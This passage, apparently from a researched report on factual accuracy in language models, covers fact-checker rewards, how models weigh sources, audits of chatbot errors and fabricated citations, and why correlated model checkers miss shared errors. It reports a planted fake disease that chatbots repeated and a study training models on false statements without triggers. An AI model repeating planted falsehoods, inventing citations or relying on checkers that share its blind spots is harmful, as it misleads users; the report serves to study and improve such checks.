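Other designs add different safeguards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts prepared before training with a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards the final answer and also each sentence of reasoning that the evidence supports, so a correct answer receives less reward if its reasoning contains false statements. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to meet the level of factuality a user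 requests, which lets the user decide how much information to give up for greater accuracy. Without this training, instructing the model to be more confident of its claims did not reliably make them more accurate.

Checking takes a lot of computing power even at this scale. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running many steps at once, but the checker used 32 high-end processors, compared with 40 for training the model and generating its answers. They didn't have people verify the results, because human checking costs an estimated $4 per answer. Instead, they used different models for training and evaluation to reduce the chance that their model had merely learned one checker's quirks.

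### When the checker learned from the same web

Using a different model as the checker doesn't help if both models learned the same falsehood. The consistency score that Tian and colleagues tested shows this problem most clearly. It worked fairly well because a model that doesn't know a fact tends to guess, and its guesses differ. But a model that has learned from thousands of web pages that Holmes says "Elementary, my dear Watson" in the stories might repeat the claim 20 times out of 20. The claim would then get a perfect score, and training would reinforce it.

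The same problem arises when a model prepares its own training data. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model writes answers, checks them for factual errors and trains on those it accepts. It is instructed to be strict about errors but to lean toward accepting a statement when unsure. The model can catch mistakes in arithmetic or logic this way, since it can work through the steps again. But it won't recognize a myth it has absorbed as an error, and it may accept an obscure falsehood because it isn't sure.

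*InFi-Check* (2026), a system for finding errors in model-written text, used two sets of models at each step so that no single model could favor its own writing. This reduces the influence of any one model's habits but does less to reduce shared errors, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. In the study of invented academic concepts described earlier, models often agreed with one another's made-up answers.

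A checker that looks things up gets evidence from outside its own weights, but that evidence may come from the same pages the model learned the error from. A web search for "Elementary, my dear Watson" can turn up many pages that wrongly attribute the line to Doyle's stories. Wikipedia is more reliable, but it is also part of most models' training data, so its errors can appear in both the answer and the reference.

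A check is more independent if it uses the original source. Anyone with the full text of Doyle's stories can search for the phrase and find that it isn't there, however many websites repeat it. Semnani and colleagues also regard consulting original sources as the way to resolve the contradictions they found in Wikipedia. For most claims in a training set, though, someone would first have to identify the original source and get hold of it.

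## How models weigh sources they read while answering

A chatbot with web search can look up whether Holmes says "Elementary, my dear Watson" in Doyle's stories instead of relying on its weights alone. The pages it finds enter its context, usually with their web addresses, which developers tend to remove from pretraining data. These addresses can show that one page comes from a Doyle society and another from a fan fiction site, but the model still has to use that information when deciding how much to trust each page.

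The software sends a query to a search engine and retrieves pages. The model reads them with their source tags, resolves any conflicts among them or with its stored knowledge, and writes an answer with citations. Mistakes at different steps can produce the same wrong answer. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a survey of 116 works, suggests locating the fault by changing the input. Researchers can give the model a verified page, replace that page with a plausible false one, or move it within the prompt. If the model answers correctly when given the verified page, the search was probably at fault.

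Models sometimes fail before they have read anything useful. In January 2026, *Wired* asked several AI platforms about the United States' capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Some answers were wildly inaccurate, including "That didn't happen", according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). A model that answers such a question from its weights can draw only on text written before the event.

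Successful searches can make a model's answers much more accurate. In an experiment by Vu and colleagues that Huang summarizes, GPT-4 answered questions about changing facts and questions with false premises. Adding search results to the prompt raised the share of answers with no false claims by 47 percentage points. Increasing the number of results from one to five added 9.2 points, and increasing it from ten to fifteen added 2.0. These gains depend on the search finding good pages, so they don't show how well a model handles bad ones.

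### Tags and repetition

To isolate the effect of source tags, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. Stored knowledge couldn't settle the question. The models chose between the two values, first without sources and then with each table attributed to a different source. For tables A and B, the effect of the sources is

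P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables alone).

If a model gives A's value a probability of 0.5 when no sources are named and 0.7 when A comes from a newspaper and B from a social media user, the effect is 0.2. The researchers averaged this effect over 7,440 pairs, showing each pair in both orders.

Every model preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Li and colleagues found a similar preference for newspapers when they finetuned a model on conflicting biographies.

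But simply repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. On the web, several quotation sites that copied "Elementary, my dear Watson" from one another might outweigh a single page by a Doyle society, although the copies add no evidence. Schuster and colleagues used finetuning to reduce this repetition bias by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

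Most models also chose a value when they could have answered "Can't be answered". Without sources, Qwen2.5 32B gave this option an average probability of 59.4%, but the three OLMo 2 models gave it 1% or less. Adding sources made little difference for most models.

A model doesn't always follow the source it says is more credible. Across 195 comparisons, the models' stated preferences usually matched their choices, but in 38 the two were opposite.

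### The SMeL Test

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examines this gap between judging a source and acting on the judgment. SMeL stands for Synthetic Media Literacy. GPT-4o wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the styles of Encyclopedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan and fanfiction.net. It also wrote rambling, conspiratorial documents with no known source. In one example, an encyclopedia entry puts a disability institute's budget at $11 billion, while a character in a story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

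The test has three tasks, and in each one the prompt tells the model to disregard untrustworthy sources and includes irrelevant web pages as filler:

1. **Ignoring dubious sources.** The only document that answers the question is fan fiction, a 4chan post or an unattributed text. The model should say that it doesn't know.
2. **Resolving contradictions.** A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures. The model should give the reliable one.
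3. **Active filtering.** The model writes a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, each with its own information. It should leave out what only the unreliable document contains.

These are the error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction. In the second and third tasks, the reliable one imitated Britannica.

| Model | Only fan fiction has the answer | Britannica contradicts it | Summary of both |
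|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose the encyclopedia over the story when they disagreed. But it almost never rejected the story when nothing contradicted it, and the story influenced nearly half of its summaries. A model may compare sources when they conflict but repeat an uncontradicted claim without checking it. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that models recognize differences in quality but have trouble not copying what they read.

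Models that reason before answering did much better at resolving contradictions. Size mattered less. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 was only slightly better than the 4-billion one. But reasoning could go wrong partway through. While planning a summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that fan fiction was "not a factual source" and should be used with caution. Its draft then alluded to a grant program that appeared only in the story, and the final summary named it.

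The researchers checked the results on real text by pairing 413 Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable sites. They inserted a contradiction about a trivial detail into each pair, such as the color of somebody's shirt. Gemini's error rate was 24.0%, but this includes the roughly 22% of cases in which it answered "I don't know." Most of its errors therefore seem to have been refusals to choose, not repetitions of the unreliable article. When asked to explain one refusal, Gemini correctly identified Reuters as more trustworthy.

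The first task is also strict, because the model has to abstain. The scores don't distinguish a model that presents the story's figure as fact from one that gives the figure and says it comes from fan fiction. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

### When a page contradicts what the model learned

The SMeL Test uses invented facts so that models can't rely on stored knowledge. With a real subject, a model may already have an answer that conflicts with the page it reads. As Huang recounts, Longpre and colleagues studied such conflicts by replacing names in documents, and Xie and colleagues by writing coherent accounts that supported a different answer. Models readily accepted a coherent account when it was the only outside evidence. How firmly a model appears in tests to hold to its stored knowledge therefore depends partly on how persuasively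 researchers write the opposing text.

The right answer depends on what the person wants to know. If a page names the former head of an institution, a model that repeats the name is right if asked who held the post according to the page, but wrong if asked who holds it now.

A method called context-aware decoding shows how an improvement on one task can do harm on another. It compares the model's predictions with and without the supplied page and favors words that the page made more probable. In a general form, the score for a word w is

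s(w) = a log P(w | question, page) − b log P(w | question).

Suppose a page wrongly gives Doyle's birth year as 1869. Without the page, the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to 1859 and 0.01 to 1869. With the page, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, so the model would still choose the right year. If a is 2 and b is 1, the scores are log(0.6² / 0.8) = log 0.45 for 1859 and log(0.3² / 0.01) = log 9 for 1869. The wrong year now scores much higher, so the model repeats the page's error.

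A test that gives credit for following whatever passage it supplies would score this as an improvement, but the first SMeL task rewards the opposite behavior. A model that always copied the passage would get full marks on the passage-following test and zero on the SMeL task, without judging any source. Training only on the passage-following test could therefore teach a model to be gullible, while training only on the SMeL task could teach it to ignore useful corrections.

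Huang proposes asking a model the same question with a verified update, with a plausible false update, with too little evidence, and with an instruction to answer as if a counterfactual document were true. Researchers would decide beforehand which source should prevail in each case, then count the justified and unjustified changes of answer. A good model would change its answer when given the verified update but not when given the false one.

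The MIST benchmark, introduced in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), comes close to this design. Each question appears in four versions that differ only in whether the added context is absent, misleading, correct or irrelevant. MIST omits Huang's instruction to answer within a counterfactual document, the condition most like a question about a novel. Its developers also adapted 800 items from public benchmarks, so some models may have seen those questions in training.

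There is little evidence so far that source labels alone resolve these conflicts. Huang reports an experiment with Astute RAG, a system that keeps retrieved passages separate from accounts the model writes from memory. Keeping the labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another, for an overall gain of 0.6.

### A disease found only in planted papers

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and said it was caused by computer screens. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that other scientists haven't reviewed) about it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" that April, and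 Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the condition.

The preprints contained plenty of warnings. The lead author's name means roughly "lying loser", the university didn't exist, and the acknowledgments thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." Models usually understand a label like this when it is in their context, but it would help only if the chatbot had retrieved that sentence. The chatbots gave these answers within months of publication, so they probably found the material by searching, although it's unclear from the press accounts whether it was also in their training data.

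The case resembles the first SMeL task, since no reliable source discussed the disease or contradicted the planted sources. Some of the answers came from asking about bixonimania by name, so the case doesn't show that chatbots often gave this diagnosis. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other possibilities first. A peer-reviewed journal later published a paper that cited the work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which gave chatbots a more respectable source to find.

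### Before and after a fact-check

In February 2026, the British charity Full Fact began asking chatbots about false claims just before publishing its articles on them, and again afterward. It used three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. An analysis published in August lists 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 from before the articles came out and six from after. Some entries involve several models.

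The articles often helped. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window corrected itself, and Grok and a Gemini model cited Full Fact when they rejected an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances. But in five of the six later errors, models repeated an earlier mistake. Two Gemini models, for example, still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. In the sixth error, Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

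Full Fact gives no total number of answers, so readers can't calculate an error rate from its list. Many of the errors involved misidentified images, and OpenAI objected that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of supplying the files. Full Fact also tested the models through developer access rather than the consumer apps. Google said that some of the Gemini models were out of date and that the chatbot on its website consistently debunked the claims when Google retested them, but by then the chatbot could find Full Fact's articles.

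Good evidence seems to help models fact-check more than extra reasoning does. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models judging claims from memory scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 in tests. Reasoning added just 0.06, and the researchers concluded that the key to better performance was access to high-quality, curated evidence.

Web access can also expose chatbots to more false claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that chatbots repeated falsehoods twice as often in August 2025 as in August 2024. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had meanwhile connected chatbots to the web and made them decline fewer questions. Perplexity, a search chatbot, went from giving no false answers to giving them 46% of the time (Euronews, 2025), while Anthropic's Claude had the lowest rate,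 at 10%.

More recent tests are more encouraging. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots debunked most of the false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that NPR and NewsGuard tested them on. The chatbots did better than search engines, although AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions. On some of the more sensitive civic topics, no chatbot repeated the central misinformation. The chatbots' more typical faults were giving outdated information and presenting rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

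### Citations that exist, support and deserve trust

A citation must point to a source that exists. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search found the original within the first three results every time. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. In 154 of Grok 3's 200 answers, the link led to an error page. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signaled doubt only 15 times.

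The Tow Center ran each query once, and few people use chatbots to trace excerpts, so its figures don't give the error rate for ordinary questions. They also predate today's models. But invented references are still a problem in research. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit by the same team that flagged thousands of suspected fabrications in published papers. In one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Some fabrications paired an invented title with an identifier that led to an unrelated paper, so a working link doesn't prove that the cited work exists.

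A real source may still fail to support the claim it is cited for. Suppose a chatbot writes that Holmes never says "Elementary, my dear Watson" in Doyle's stories and that films made the phrase famous. If it cites a page that discusses only the stories, the citation supports only the first half of the sentence. Huang distinguishes between checking whether the cited sources together support everything in the statement and checking whether each one contributes something.

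Journalists at 22 public broadcasters evaluated answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them and major factual errors in 20%, according to the German broadcaster DW. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had some form of misattribution, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for Perplexity and Copilot. Those figures include answers with no sources at all, so they don't measure how often a cited source failed to support the claim.

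A citation can pass both checks and still point to an unreliable source. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, a Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. An answer that cited the bixonimania preprints would have had the same problem. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) therefore measures whether sources are credible separately from whether they support the answer. It also asks about each claim in two ways, as a fact-checker would and as someone who already believes it would, because a question that assumes a falsehood can affect both the search and the response.

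## Checking answers before they are given

An answer can cite real, reliable pages and still contain a false sentence. To catch such sentences, a developer can add a step that checks the model's draft before the user sees it. How much this helps depends on where the checker gets its evidence, because a checker with the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote the draft will miss the mistakes those gaps cause.

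### Check questions, repeated answers and searches

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own draft from memory:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that test the claims in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers.

In one example, a model lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where Clinton was born, the model answers Chicago, and it leaves her out of the final list.

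A model that can see its draft while answering the check questions tends to repeat the draft's errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore tried hiding the draft during the third step. The table shows results for Llama 65B on questions asking for people of a given profession born in a given city.

| Method | Correct names per answer | Wrong names per answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
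| Draft visible | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Draft hidden, all questions in one prompt | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Draft hidden, one prompt per question | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

The best version removed about three quarters of the wrong names but also a third of the correct ones. On a harder set of lists, using one prompt per question cut wrong names from 4.05 to 1.52 per answer and removed almost no correct ones.

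Later results on hiding the draft are mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a Claude model reviewed 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that it had written, with 150 errors planted in them. Its F1 score was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session where it had done the writing, a difference that could be due to chance. However, this test used planted errors rather than the model's own. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work, but caught the same errors when the text came from someone else.

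Another method looks for disagreement between answers. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, gave a model the same prompt 20 more times, then checked each sentence of the original answer against each new answer. In one version, a model judges whether the new answer supports the sentence, and the sentence's score is

S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀) / 20,

where x is 0 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 0.5 for anything else. If only two of the 20 new answers support a claim about where somebody was born, the score is 0.9, and the model probably made the birthplace up. On 1,908 sentences by GPT-3, 73% of them at least partly inaccurate, this approach found errors considerably better than the probabilities GPT-3 had assigned to its own words.

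Agreement among a model's answers is weaker evidence that they are correct when the model repeats the same wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on graduate-level science questions with four options. The largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. When a smaller model that reasoned step by step was that consistent, it was wrong on 28% of the questions. Agreement still predicted correctness to some extent in every test, but least well for the model whose answers agreed most often.

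A search-based check relies on documents instead of the model's memory. SAFE, a method that Google researchers introduced in 2024, splits an answer into individual facts, has a model write search queries about each one, and judges whether the results support it. VeriScore, whose verdicts served as training rewards in an experiment described earlier, works similarly.

### Why checking can be easier than answering

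Checking from memory can work only if a model sometimes recognizes an error it has just made. To say when *A Study in Scarlet* first appeared, a model has to choose 1887 from all possible years, but checking that date only requires a choice between yes and no. Skill at one task doesn't guarantee skill at the other. In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (Guan, Dodge and colleagues, 2024), the model that wrote the least factual text of the models tested was the best at checking facts.

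*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three forms of this generation-verification gap. The factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognizing it. The computational gap appears in problems such as sudoku, where checking a finished grid takes much less work than filling it in. The aesthetic gap appears when someone can recognize a great poem but couldn't write one. Davidson and colleagues studied the factual gap, which researchers can measure objectively and trace to particular training texts.

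Researchers finetuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences. Every model learned to judge statements about the facts before it could produce the facts itself, and in most models this gap closed with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts but could still recognize many of them. A model that recognizes a fact but can't produce it may therefore have seen the fact too few times in training, or may have partly forgotten it.

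Updating a fact caused a different problem. After training on sentences that gave a new answer, the models produced the new answer but accepted both it and the old one when checking statements, so they would approve outdated claims. The training text included no statement that the old answer was wrong.

The researchers looked for the gap in commercial models by asking about stock market closing values, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They created false statements by altering the numbers, for example changing a basketball score by up to ten points. The models had no web search and used a low reasoning setting.

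| Model | Questions answered correctly | True statements accepted | False statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

These figures make the gap look larger than it is, because guessing "yes" or "no" at random would be right half the time. GPT 5.4 judged 73% of statements correctly on average, 23 points better than chance. It also leaned toward "yes", and more reasoning strengthened this tendency without helping it answer more questions. The share of true statements it accepted rose to 90%, while the share of false statements it rejected fell to 61%.

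Still, checking can settle questions that a model can't answer reliably. GPT 5.4 gave the right score for only half the basketball games from around 2013, but when shown a score, it accepted 80% of true ones and rejected 88% of false ones. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model judges each score separately and its mistakes are independent, it will accept only the right one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise, it will accept both or neither.

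How much checking from memory helps depends on how much has been written about the subject. The models could neither supply the numbers from old lottery draws nor check them reliably, but they could do both for recent stock market values. Checking helps most between these extremes, with facts that a model has seen often enough to recognize but not to recall.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose a chatbot's drafts contain 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. A checker catches 80 of the false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 true ones, or 45. This leaves 855 true claims and 20 false ones, so 2.3% of the remaining 875 are false.

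A second, equally accurate checker whose mistakes were independent of the first's would catch 16 of those 20 false claims, but would also reject about 43 more true ones. About 816 claims would remain, of which four, or 0.5%, would be false. A second checker that made the same mistakes as the first would approve all 20 false claims.

Most pairs of checkers fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that both checkers accept:

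p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the example, both shares are 0.2, so the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ. If the checkers' mistakes on true claims have the same correlation, the results are as follows:

| Correlation between errors | False claims left | True claims left | Share false |
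|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4 | 812 | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 823 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 834 | 1.4% |
| 1 (same mistakes) | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the answers of 15 open-weight models. With that correlation, a second checker would remove 12 of the 20 remaining false claims, compared with 16 if its errors were independent of the first checker's.

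The quality of each checker matters too. With GPT 5.4's rates from the table of commercial models, a single check would leave 36 false claims and 738 true ones, so 4.7% of the remaining claims would be false. Those rates come from tests on deliberately difficult facts, and the model would probably do better on ordinary claims.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models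 that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

The same thing happens when models judge statements. In the study by Davidson and colleagues, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score 17.2% of the time, more than twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. For stock market values, they did so 3.0% of the time, more than three times the expected rate.

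Choosing a checker from another company does little to prevent both models from accepting the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues used truth probes on the models' activations and found an average error correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, the share was slightly higher across families. The individual models' error rates mattered more than whether the models came from the same family.

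Larger panels don't escape the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A fact-checker makes the same kind of judgment when it compares a claim with a source. To estimate how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth, Kohli used

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

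where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member did better than the panel.

Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, but those people often disagreed, so some of the model answers counted as wrong may be defensible readings. A panel can also help when no member stands out. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 judge configurations used to check product data were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any one alone.

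*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports that, in a panel of three judges, giving less weight to those with similar errors worked better than a simple majority vote. In Kohli's tests, however, better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

Models do make very different errors on some tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether research reports and programs met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% for the reports and 20.6% for the programs. GPT-5.4 was often too strict about the programs, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. The overlap may be higher for factual claims, because strictness varies by model, whereas a popular myth is more likely to mislead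 several models that learned from much of the same text.

A second model also helped in Song's experiment. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

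Researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both statements, they must share at least one error. Depending on the dataset, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It can't expose the others because, in those cases, at least one model accepted only the false statement, which looks the same as a confident correct answer.

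### Why repeated checks stop helping

If one check leaves too many errors, a developer might run the same checker several times and keep only the answers that pass every time. Han calculates what happens when the checks share weaknesses. In one example, half the answers are wrong before checking, each check misses 30% of the wrong ones on average, and the correlation between checks is 0.3. Han assumes for simplicity that the checks never reject a right answer.

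| Number of checks | Answers still wrong, independent checks | Answers still wrong, correlated checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The early checks remove the easy errors, leaving mostly errors that tend to fool this checker. Repeating the check can't remove errors that the checker never catches. In the example with 1,000 claims, suppose the checker always accepts ten of the 100 false claims, perhaps because they are popular myths. Even if it eventually caught the other 90 and kept every true claim, ten of the remaining 910 claims, or 1.1%, would be false.

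Taking a majority vote among repeated checks can make the verdict less accurate. On a difficult question, most checks may be wrong, and adding more votes then makes the wrong verdict more likely to win. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports this effect with eight model judges. It also finds that wrong answers from stronger models are more likely to pass a fixed set of tests. A developer who upgrades the model that writes the answers should therefore measure the checker's error rates again.

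### Memory and outside evidence

Han concludes that developers gain more from making a check less like the original answer, for example by giving the checker outside evidence, than from repeating it. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested this idea on medical exam questions that a model had answered the same way all eight times. Between 13.4% and 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong, depending on the exam. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers tested. When the model also received documents with evidence against its answer, it changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Irrelevant documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong answers, so the effect depended on the content of the evidence.

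Even this check missed most of the wrong answers. Because right answers were much more common than wrong ones, the check can overturn more right answers than wrong ones even if it rarely overturns a right one. Suppose 134 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, as on one of the exams, and the check overturns 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones. It would then overturn about 27 wrong answers and 35 right ones. When given the evidence, Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, abandoned 54.2% of its wrong answers, but also as many as 28.3% of its right ones.

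A model's memory and a general web search may both contain a myth such as the claim that Sherlock Holmes says "Elementary, my dear Watson" in Doyle's stories, so the best outside evidence is the text of the stories.

A checker may have no memory of very recent events and no reliable documents about them. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested whether it could instead use knowledge of common persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. GPT-4o-mini, answering as simulated American adults, rated the believability of 40 true claims and 240 AI-generated false claims on a scale from 1 to 7. All the claims concerned events after its training data ended.

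Without a briefing, true claims scored 0.77 points higher than false ones on average. A briefing on the strategies raised the difference to 1.61 points, and adding a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false raised it to 2.06. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the briefing helped only when it included the reminder. The strategies alone lowered that model's ratings of true claims and halved the difference from 0.88 to 0.44 points, but adding the reminder raised it to 1.96.

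Detecting persuasive language could help a chatbot screen social media posts it finds in a search. It is less likely to help with the chatbot's own drafts, where a wrong date or an invented birthplace usually appears in a neutral sentence.

### The cost in time and true claims

Every method adds computation. Chain-of-Verification needs 13 prompts instead of one when it asks ten check questions in separate prompts, though the software can answer the ten questions at the same time. SelfCheckGPT needs 20 extra answers, plus 160 comparisons for a passage of eight sentences. Search adds time to find and read pages, and a full check with the original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer.

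The loss of true claims can be the more serious problem. If each check rejected a random 5% of true claims, ten checks in a row would discard 361 of the 900 in the example. Fewer are lost when a checker keeps rejecting the same claims, but those may be of a particular kind, such as correct statements in unusual wording. Han shows that repeated checks can eventually make the remaining answers less reliable if fewer true claims than false ones nearly always pass.

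Checking also removes more true claims for each false one as the drafts improve. When 100 of 1,000 claims are false, the single checker in the example removes 80 false claims and 45 true ones. When only ten are false, it removes eight false claims and about 50 true ones. The share of false claims still falls, from 1% to 0.2%. A developer could keep the rejected claims and mark them as doubtful, but about 86% of those warnings would be on true claims.

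## What tests of factual accuracy miss

Developers who add source tags, clean up training data or install a checker usually judge the result by asking the model factual questions and counting the right answers. But a model can pass such a test and still act on falsehoods it learned in training. Its score also depends on how the test treats guesses, whether the answer key is correct, who or what grades the answers, and whether the test repeats questions.

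### Guess the Capital

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They then compared the models' direct answers about capitals with the decisions those answers led to in a game.

The game has eight cards, each naming a city. One is a country's true capital, one is the false capital from training, and the other six are distractors. A simple program has to pick the capital using only the model's answers to seven questions. Each question lists four of the cities and asks whether the country's capital is among them. The model never sees the whole board, and its training doesn't mention the game.

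Each card has its own pattern of seven answers, and any two patterns differ in exactly four places. The program picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so a single wrong answer can't change the pick. For France, three of the questions have the same right answer whether the model takes Paris or Berlin to be the capital. The other four separate the two cities. Berlin can beat Paris only if at least three of those four answers point to Berlin, or two if the tie-break favors it. The program's rule never changes, so a different pick on the same board can come only from different answers.

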